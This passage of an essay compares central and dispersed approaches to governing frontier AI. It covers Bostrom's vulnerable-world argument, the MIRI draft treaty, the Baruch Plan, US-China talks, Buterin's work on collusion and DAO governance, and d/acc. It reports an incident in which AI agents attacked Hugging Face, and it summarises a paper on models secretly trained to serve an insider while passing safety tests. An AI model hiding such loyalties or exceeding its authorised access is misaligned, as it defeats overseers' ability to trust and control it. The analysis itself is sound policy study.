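Chinese state media attacked the proposal as an attempt to protect America's lead. *China Daily*, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", and said that a framework without China was "not quite global". The criticism has some basis in Amodei's own words. He wants pacing to preserve the American lead, and his November essay proposes safety talks with China alongside continued export controls. A Chinese official could reasonably find an invitation to slow down less attractive when it comes from a country that is also restricting China's access to chips.

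Amodei replies that democracies shouldn't let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain China. He wants both precautions and restraints because, as the earlier calculation shows, a larger lead gives the companies more time to be careful. But export controls may also make a wider agreement harder to reach, and a lead allows only a limited delay. The less someone trusts China to keep an agreement, the more weight they will give the controls over the rest of the plan, and the less they will worry about the effect on the talks.

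Much of this dispute depends on whether compliance can be verified. Evaluators embedded in Californian laboratories can't see what a laboratory in Beijing is doing, and the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to take each other's word for it. Holland & Knight expects global coordination to require international inspections and considers such coordination the most distant and speculative part of the plan. Until those inspections exist, an agreement among American developers can gain at most about as much time as their lead over foreign rivals, which they have to estimate without access to those rivals' laboratories.

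## The case for a central authority

An agreement among American developers stops working when an outsider catches up, because the members can't make the outsider stop. Supporters of a central authority see the same weakness in every voluntary scheme. They think escaping some incentive traps requires a body that can command everyone, including those who never agreed.

Suppose a careless developer has a 5% chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster. Ten such developers together have about a 40% chance of causing one within a year. If nine of them become careful enough to pose no risk, the yearly chance falls to 5%. But if the tenth carries on for ten years, it has about a 40% chance of causing the disaster by itself. Restraint by most of the industry therefore gives more time to act, but someone still has to stop the last developer.

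Fines and lawsuits come too late for a disaster of this kind. Someone has to be able to forbid the dangerous step beforehand, and the developer has to obey even if it believes its model is safe.

Voluntary schemes also struggle to enforce their own rules, because whoever punishes a cheat bears the loss while everyone benefits. Suppose ten countries have agreed to limit AI training, and a trading partner breaks the limit. Any one of the ten could make it stop by imposing sanctions. The country imposing them would lose 2, and each of the ten, including itself, would gain 1. The ten would gain 10 in total, but the country that acted would end up 1 worse off, so each waits for another to act. The ten could agree to punish members that fail to impose sanctions, but whoever carried out that punishment would bear a loss too.

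Small communities have found ways to stop free riding on enforcement. Törbel, for example, let the official who collected its fines keep half of each. A central authority can pay its inspectors out of compulsory taxes. But setting up the authority also takes resources and benefits everyone, so countries can free ride on that too. Supporters can reply that countries have to solve this problem only once, whereas in a voluntary scheme they face it every time a country breaks the rules.

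### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known general argument for stronger central powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

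Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a bomb that required only glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have tried to suppress the discovery, but other physicists would have rediscovered it. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be enough to destroy a great many cities.

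His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for a world order with three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
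- People's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
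|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from common materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to do enormous harm | Nuclear weapons that favour whoever strikes first |
| 2b | A great many people have an incentive to do slight harm, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith and overlook a fatal risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

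Type 1 vulnerabilities mainly require policing. Persuasion would help little, because nobody knows how few malicious people would be enough. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. His most extreme remedy is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, and software monitors the recordings for signs of an attack. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output.

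Domestic policing can't solve type 2a, because the offenders are states or other powerful organisations. It doesn't solve type 2b either, since a state may be able to control its own polluters but prefer to free ride on other states' efforts. Solving either type requires something that can make states cooperate. Some type 1 vulnerabilities require it too, because a single state that refused to police its citizens could let someone start a pandemic that killed billions elsewhere. Bostrom remarks that effective global governance would make the first-strike problem trivial to solve, by forbidding such weapons and sending inspectors. This is true, but all the difficulty lies in creating that governance.

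The race among frontier developers looks most like a type 2a vulnerability, and Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that could create one. AI could also create a type 1 vulnerability if anyone could download a model that helped them make a pandemic virus.

A central authority would be much less help with type 0. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Better coordination wouldn't have corrected their calculation. In a type 0 disaster, by definition, the people responsible would have gone ahead even if well coordinated, and an authority that shared their mistake would have approved.

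Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that his hypothesis is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, although he acknowledges that a captured world government might never allow a better alternative. The power he has in mind would settle only disputes in which failure would devastate civilisation. In theory, a dominant superpower could supply it.

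He argues for building this power early because it may be impossible to build in time later. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that nuclear war could break out at any moment, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A new vulnerability might leave only days or hours to respond. But because the hypothesis names no technology and sets no date, someone can accept it and still doubt that AI is the black ball. The hypothesis therefore supports preparing emergency powers more strongly than it supports any particular authority over AI.

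### Who would decide, inspect and punish

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies into seven models. Some of these bodies would only collect evidence, build agreement or share the benefits of AI. The more powerful bodies differ mainly in who makes decisions, who inspects and who punishes.

| Design | Who decides | Who inspects | Who punishes |
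|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing | A national regulator | The regulator or auditors it approves | The regulator and national courts |
| Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States, by treaty | International inspectors | Other states |
| Single joint project | The governments that own it | Its own staff, plus inspectors who look for rival projects | The governments that own it |
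| The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | A council led by the United States and China | A technical body and national intelligence agencies | Members of the coalition |

A licensing law would reverse the burden of proof, because developers would have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, as drug companies do before selling a drug. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to have an audit, but they won't need the state's permission to release a model. Licensing would end the incentive trap among domestic developers without a treaty, because none of them could gain by refusing to take part. It would not bind laboratories abroad, and a government that feared falling behind them might issue licences too readily.

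An agency modelled on the IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, would address the problem of foreign laboratories. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has expressed support for such a body, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). That draft treaty would impose a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *International AI Institutions* cautions that proposals that copy decades-old organisations often underestimate how much has changed. States now tend to extend existing bodies rather than create new ones, and American policy has moved towards non-binding agreements.

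A single joint project would put the most dangerous research in one laboratory that many countries own together, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. Its members would have no reason to race one another. They would still have to stop everyone else from starting a rival project, which would require an inspection system. The laboratory could also make a type 0 mistake, since its researchers would have more time without competition but could still misjudge whether a model is safe.

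The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. They therefore want a coalition that most countries join and that can act against those that don't.

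The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times as much computing power. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. To find existing chips, governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

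These limits would soon become ineffective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² a little over four years from now, and its makers could train it without telling anyone. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the permitted 16 chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two more years of research, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 80 days. A breakthrough could come with much less warning. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, may have saved about two years' worth of computing progress.

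The draft would therefore also ban some AI research and have inspectors interview researchers. This may be feasible, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But an idea is much easier to hide than a building full of chips, so the research ban is the part of the draft that most resembles the hopeless effort to suppress nuclear physics in Bostrom's story.

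Punishment would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and members could then use other means to disrupt a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create tools that governments could abuse. They think the current race is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule than the agreement is, and that the dangers of racing towards superintelligence outweigh the other drawbacks.

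The council would begin with two members, China and the United States, and neither could outvote the other. If one broke the rules, the other could protest, retaliate or leave, but no higher body could overrule the offender. The treaty would create a central authority over most of the world, but the two countries that matter most would be bound only by an agreement between rivals. The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed partly because it tried to avoid such an arrangement.

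### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal oversaw for the American State Department proposed putting nuclear energy under an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. They didn't want countries to run their own plants under inspection, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and inspectors would have had to guess what each country intended. If only the Authority could lawfully run such a plant, finding one run by anyone else would prove a breach.

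Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a modified plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift and certain punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the control system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, then arrange controls. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto.

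Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its nuclear industry while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was building them. Even if both governments preferred a world without nuclear weapons, neither wanted to go first. Smaller simultaneous steps might have reduced the danger, but the American monopoly made it hard to find Soviet concessions of equal value.

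The veto mattered because the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN, so Moscow saw a body that decided by majority as American-controlled. Removing the veto might have achieved less than Baruch hoped, because any serious punishment of a great power would have risked war whatever the voting rules.

On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and it went no further. Both countries had kept working on bombs in the meantime. The United States tested one at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch presented the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. Spies helped the Soviet scientists, but Bostrom notes that they would have succeeded within another year or two anyway. A country that close to a bomb had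 little reason to accept a permanent ban while its rival kept the knowledge of how to build one. Historians still disagree about whether milder terms could have worked.

An AI treaty would face the same sequencing problem. If inspectors examine how companies train their models before any country accepts limits, the country with the best models reveals the most. If the limits come first, nobody can tell who is keeping them. AI also lacks the clear evidence of a violation that Acheson and Lilienthal hoped to create, because the chips that train a dangerous model also run ordinary products. The MIRI draft would make any large unmonitored collection of chips illegal, whatever its stated purpose, so that finding one would be evidence of a violation.

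### A narrower bargain on nuclear weapons

The IAEA began work in 1957. Its job was to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that countries didn't divert nuclear material to weapons, but it didn't own their plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested a weapon could keep theirs, but they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

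This arrangement splits the powers that Baruch wanted to combine. The member states make the rules, the IAEA inspects, and the Security Council decides on any punishment. The five recognised nuclear powers are also the Council's permanent members, so each can veto action against itself or an ally.

Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons, and he gives treaties and other non-proliferation efforts part of the credit. Alliances probably deserve some too, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. The failures show the limits of inspection. Iraq hid a weapons programme until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

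The bargain lasted partly because it required the least of the states most able to wreck it, so it is a poor model for restraining the leaders in AI. An equivalent treaty would let countries with frontier developers continue and stop the rest from catching up, even though many of the accidents people worry about would happen at the frontier. It would do more to limit the spread of dangerous systems to new owners, but even there AI is harder to control than uranium. A thief who copies a trained model leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't detect the theft by counting what remains.

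Scher and colleagues' draft keeps the exchange, offering countries that join security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But it would also require the United States and China to stop, so it depends on superpower restraint that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked without.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has the nearest thing to a central authority over frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would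 be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest fine under the Illinois audit law.

These powers bind any company that wants to sell in Europe, wherever it is based. A developer could still withhold a model from Europe, or use it only inside its own laboratory elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on an internal model, so a regulator that mainly controls access to a market might have had little power over the experiment.

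Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, doubt that Europe has the will or resources to lead. Pressure from industry, fear of American retaliation and concern about growth have shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow its code of practice for general-purpose models, but the code isn't binding. According to the paper, €1 billion has been set aside to implement and enforce the EU's AI Act, while industry estimates put worldwide investment by the largest computing companies at $527 billion in 2026 alone.

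A regulator can spend less than the companies it regulates, since reading a safety report costs far less than training a model, but it needs enough experts to know when the report is wrong. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, so it is not yet clear how it would treat a leading American model if the US government objected.

### Whether Washington should overrule the states

In the United States, the argument about central authority is mostly about preemption, where a national law prevents states from making their own rules on the same matter. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal state laws by himself, so the order relied on lawsuits, conditions on federal funding and a request for legislation.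 Illinois and California still passed their audit laws the following year.

Supporters of federal preemption say that developers can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules for one model. They also point out that a large state can in effect regulate the whole country, because few companies would build a separate product for California. Opponents reply that Congress moves slowly and that, in the US, only states have required outside audits of frontier developers.

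Preemption centralises the power to make rules, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. A federal law could replace state audits with a licensing agency, which would create the central authority this view calls for. It could also replace them with voluntary promises, leaving no government with the final say over developers. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the Trump administration as trying to shield the industry from binding regulation, so the second outcome is a serious possibility.

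One compromise is a federal minimum that states may exceed. It would keep states from competing for developers by weakening their rules, and would leave state regulators in place if the federal one failed. Rules would still vary somewhat between states, so a company that mainly wants uniform rules would gain less than the public would.

### Talks between the United States and China

No body has authority over both American and Chinese AI developers, and the two governments haven't proposed one. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which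 are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The Americans call it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese call it an AI dialogue.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted each side to be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents.

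Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that to support such a channel, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff for the purpose. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

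Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and pledged more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to supervising a system that chooses its own targets, so the value of this promise depends on details the two sides still have to define.

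Three days before the summit, the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China threatened countermeasures. In the MIRI draft, export controls on chips are mainly aimed at countries that stay outside the agreement, but the United States is using similar restrictions against China, a prospective partner.

The dialogue could still be a first step, because Scher and colleagues also propose transparency and confidence-building before any limits. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, is more doubtful. He suggested that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States leads in AI and China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

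### Whether it would take a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think this deadlock has causes that better diplomacy can't remove. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees no reason to accept outside limits. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Countries further behind want access to AI more than they want strict rules. International bodies can't enforce their decisions, and governments disagree even about basic facts, partly because companies hold most of the evidence.

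They conclude that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, countries agreed on international nuclear safety rules that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and tougher capital requirements for banks. But the disjointed response to COVID-19 shows that countries can also fail to coordinate in a crisis. In the cases they study, governments did best when they could use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems.

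They therefore advise governments to draft treaties that they can adopt quickly, agree in advance on which risks are unacceptable, give their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and develop ways to shut down a dangerous model. Such powers would need defined triggers and democratic oversight, because a crisis weakens the usual checks on whoever takes charge.

The historical examples support a central authority less than they first appear to. The Financial Stability Board can't command national governments, which write the international banking standards into their own laws. One of the agreements that followed Chernobyl requires countries to notify others of an accident that could affect them, a rule closer to the US–China incident channel than to Baruch's Authority. In both cases, a severe shock led governments to coordinate better, but they kept the final say.

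The summer of 2026 was a small test of the argument. Four months after the Chatham House paper appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by the end of September there was a voluntary accord in Washington and an agreement with China to hold talks. That was quick by diplomatic standards, but neither gave anyone the power to stop a developer. Perhaps the incident did too little damage. A worse one might change more minds, but people can learn from a disaster only if they and their institutions survive it, and the strongest argument for a central authority concerns disasters too severe to recover from.

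## The case for keeping power dispersed

A body strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project could do irreversible harm if the wrong people gained control of it. Those who prefer dispersed power therefore count a permanent takeover among the disasters that governance must prevent. They also doubt that more coordination is always safer, because a group that learns to act together can use that ability against everyone else.

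Vitalik Buterin has done much to develop this view. He co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain together so that no single owner can rewrite it. In "On Collusion" (2019), an essay in his collection *Proof of Stake*, and in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), he argued that designers of institutions can handle a selfish individual fairly easily, but a group that cooperates against a larger group is much harder to deal with. His examples include sellers who fix prices, lobbyists who bribe politicians, and citizens who sacrifice themselves for a country that is waging an aggressive war. In each case, people overcome the temptation to free ride, and their cooperation harms outsiders.

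### A prize that any majority can take

In Buterin's example, three people start with equal shares of a prize worth 1, and any two of them can agree to take it all.

| Round | A | B | C | Who made the new deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Everyone |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A and B |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | A and C |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | B and C |

Each new deal makes both of its members better off than in the previous round, and the person they exclude can always tempt one of them away.

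No division of the prize is stable. A and B will break away unless their shares add up to at least 1, and the same is true of A and C, and of B and C. Adding the three conditions counts each share twice, so twice the total must be at least 3. The shares would therefore have to add up to at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1. Game theorists call this an empty core, meaning that for any outcome, some coalition can do better for its members.

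Dutta, Levine and Modica (2018), in *Collusion constrained equilibrium*, studied games in which groups coordinate their members' choices. They found that an equilibrium need not exist under their definition of collusion, so they had to work with a weaker definition. When players choose separately, by contrast, every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, as long as players can choose at random among their options.

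Buterin thinks this instability helps explain why no political system is fully satisfactory. Real coalitions last longer than those in the model, because people feel loyalty and sign contracts. But the model also assumes that the loser can always make another offer, so instability protects whoever is losing. If A and B could use their winnings to shut C out permanently, the game would end in round 2.

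### Making harmful deals harder

Banning all coordination would leave dispersed groups unable to repair their mistakes or resist an attack. Regulators also can't usually recognise collusion from a single action. Buterin's *Coordination, Good and Bad* gives the example of three sellers who might charge $5 to $10 when acting independently, depending on their costs, and $8 to $13 when colluding. They might charge $8.75 in either case. Buterin therefore looks for ways to make harmful deals difficult while leaving useful ones possible.

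Buying votes can cost far less than the harm it causes. Suppose 10,000 people vote on a proposal that would cost each of them $20, and each voter thinks their vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result. Selling their vote costs them 2 cents on average, so a bribe of 3 cents is enough. A briber could buy a majority for about $150 and impose $200,000 of losses. A secret ballot helps because voters can't prove how they voted, so the briber can't tell who kept the bargain.

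Secrecy of this kind works by making promises impossible to verify, but rivals in a pacing agreement must be able to verify each other's promises. AI governance probably needs both secrecy and verification. Developers would have to show evaluators how they train a model, but the evaluators could vote in secret on whether to halt its training, making it harder for a developer to reward or punish any one of them.

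Buterin also favours rewards for whistleblowers, penalties that fall hardest on those who approved a bad decision, and separation of powers. For changes to a blockchain's rules, he proposes consulting the project's published plans, its main developers, the holders of its currency, its users and its established norms, treating none of them as decisive on its own. He supports this with a passage from Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* that recommends setting several imperfect systems against one another in the hope that they fail in different places.

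Some barriers to collusion exist without anyone designing them. Conspirators may quarrel over how to divide the gains, or one of them may expose the plan. Ethereum's miners, who then ran the computers that added transactions to the ledger, once raised the network's capacity limit from 6.7 million to 8 million units without discussing it with the core developers. Organising an attack on users would have been much riskier, because any participant could have exposed it. AI companies may similarly find it easier to share incident reports than to work together to hide dangerous test results.

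### Leaving with a copy

If a harmful coalition wins anyway, the members of a blockchain can fork it, which means copying its software and ledger and continuing under different rules. In early 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought a company that held a large share of the coins on Steem, a blockchain for social media. The elected operators froze those coins, and Sun replaced the operators with the help of cryptocurrency exchanges that voted with their customers' deposits. Much of the community then moved to a copy called Hive, which left out most of the coins used to vote for the takeover.

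Forking is a stronger threat than leaving. In the simulations by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, centres kept exploiting members because they could replace those who left. Hive's founders copied the ledger and took much of the community with them, which made Steem less valuable to the people who had taken control of it.

AI users can fork a model that they can download, by copying it and running their own version, but customers of a closed model have nothing to copy. The right to leave also protects people much better from a bad ruler than from other people's accidents, and it can't get anyone out of a pandemic.

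### The DAO theft and the minority that refused

The best-known fork reversed a theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum that had no managers. Its rules were written as a computer program, and people who bought its tokens could vote on its investments. By the end of May 2016 they had put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $150 million.

To protect minorities, the program let dissatisfied members split off into a new fund with their share of the money. But it moved the money before it reduced the member's recorded balance. On 17 June an attacker repeatedly made the split request before the balance was reduced, and took about 3.6 million ether.

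Ethereum's community took 33 days to reverse the theft:

1. The rules of the new fund prevented anyone from withdrawing the stolen ether for about four weeks, which gave the community time to respond.
2. Volunteers used the same flaw to move the rest of the money out of the attacker's reach.
3. Developers wrote an update that would have made miners refuse any transaction involving the stolen ether, but dropped it after researchers found that attackers could use it to jam the network.
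4. The developers then wrote a fork that moved the ether to a new program from which the investors could withdraw it.
5. In an advisory vote, 87% of the participating ether favoured the fork. But as Buterin notes, turnout was only 4.5%, so the holders of about 4% of all ether had voted for it.
6. On 20 July most miners and users adopted the new version.

A minority of Ethereum users refused to reverse the theft because they thought that if people could rewrite the ledger for a good reason, they could also rewrite it for a bad one. They kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never undone.

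Nobody could force either group to accept the other's ledger. The developers had a great deal of influence because they wrote the fork, but they still had to persuade others to run it. The episode is good evidence that people can coordinate quickly without a ruler, at least when they can see the damage and undo it. The lock on withdrawals and the ability to restore the ledger were both essential, and there might be no equivalent of either in an AI accident.

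### Who votes in these organisations

"DAO" has since become the general name for a decentralised autonomous organisation, which people govern through software and votes on a blockchain. Most DAOs give one vote for each token, so wealthier people can buy more influence, as Balietti, Saggese and colleagues explain in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025). In 2022 the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis examined ten major DAOs and reported that in several of them, less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power.

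Turnout is often low too. According to Buterin, it never reached 10% in The DAO's votes on proposals. On BitShares, a blockchain designed around voting, the most popular delegate had support from only 17% of the vote. The top delegate on Lisk, another such blockchain, had 30%, but two groups held 88 of the 101 delegate positions. Both groups paid people to vote for them and required their members to vote for one another. These figures are several years old, but Balietti and colleagues still list token concentration and low participation among the main problems of DAOs.

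The two problems make each other worse. If only 10% of tokens vote, slightly more than 5% are enough to win. Buterin pointed out in 2019 that an attacker could borrow tokens, vote and return them instead of buying them. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion of cryptocurrency, used it to win a vote in the Beanstalk project, emptied reserves worth roughly $180 million and repaid the loan within seconds.

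Haeusle (2023) reports that bribery in DAOs happens openly and that some software is made specifically to arrange it. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argued that software can also run a secret vote-buying cartel whose members don't have to trust one another. Members could recognise genuine messages but could also forge messages that would convince outsiders.

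Giving each person one vote wouldn't necessarily solve this. Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, required its members to keep proving that they were unique humans. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found that hidden pools quickly formed anyway, and many members were not acting independently. Some pools were cooperative, but "puppeteers" controlled most and at best paid the participants for proving their uniqueness.

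As a partial remedy, Buterin proposes keeping important votes advisory. If software carries out the result automatically, a bribed vote takes effect, whereas people can ignore an advisory vote that they think is corrupt. The organisers of the 2016 vote, for example, excluded addresses that belonged to known exchanges. This relies on human judgement, which raises the question of whose judgement counts. Blockchains have shown that rules can last without a central owner, but not that such rules keep power dispersed.

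### How AI could help a small group seize power

Anyone who wants to seize power in a country has always needed the help of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could replace these people, and identifies three routes to a coup.

- A leader could demand personally loyal AI systems. A head of state who replaced much of the army with such systems would no longer have to worry about a mutiny.
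- An insider at an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly while it passed its safety tests. If governments and armies then adopted the model, they would be adopting that loyalty too.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to far better planning, hacking or weapons design before anyone else could respond.

In the majority game, the excluded player was protected because a member of the winning coalition might accept a better offer. Obedient AI systems wouldn't accept one, so they could make a narrow coalition much more stable, even one that treated everyone else badly.

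A single AI project would make all three routes easier. It would have one chain of command, and no rival laboratory would have an equally capable model to look for hidden loyalties or resist an attack. This is a serious objection to putting the most advanced research in one joint laboratory. It applies less to a treaty that halts the research, because inspectors who count chips would not control a superhuman AI workforce. But a treaty that exempted military projects would leave the danger in place.

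Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that even a single project could adopt, such as auditing models for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with a coup, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities. Their argument is a forecast about systems that don't yet exist. Having more laboratories would also give more people the chance to attempt a coup. Several projects protect one another only if they stay close in ability, so dividing AI development among ten companies would help little if one of them could leave the other nine far behind within weeks. 80,000 Hours' interview with Buterin opens with the worry that one sudden discovery could let its owner find every further improvement first and "take over everything".

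### Building defences instead of a stronger centre

Buterin proposes making attacks less effective instead of centralising control. He first described the idea in 2023 and updated it in *d/acc* (2025), whose title stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. These technologies include secure software, fast vaccine production, clean indoor air and tools for checking disputed claims.

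Buterin imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. Most buildings already have good air filters, and people carry testers that can detect the virus in a room. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and filters cut this to 1.5. If 60% of people then respond to warnings in a way that blocks two-thirds of their infections, the figure falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 2/3), or 0.9. (All these rates except the 60% are invented.) The outbreak then shrinks without anyone having to compel the 40% who do nothing.

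Central authority is attractive because, if one careless actor could destroy everyone, someone would have to control every actor. Strong defences would keep the damage small, so society could tolerate a few people who break the rules. *d/acc* also argues that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. For example, the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. Buterin thinks an AI disaster is most likely to come from a military project, and national safety laws tend to exempt such projects.

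Defence has its own incentive trap, because someone who pays to clean the air in a station protects thousands of people who paid nothing. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that societies often undersupply safety and security for this reason, and that Buterin hadn't explained how to fix this. Supporters of the programme accept that funding is a problem, and Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026), in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, want better ways to decide which projects reduce harm and to fund them.

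Part of the 2025 essay's answer is quadratic funding, in which a public pool adds to private donations and favours projects with many donors. In its basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project would receive $10,000 if a hundred people gave $1 each, but $100 if one person gave $100. That one person could also raise the total to $10,000 by splitting the donation among a hundred fake identities. Buterin warned in 2019 that, without safeguards, a mechanism that helps scattered people coordinate will also help coordinated people extract money.

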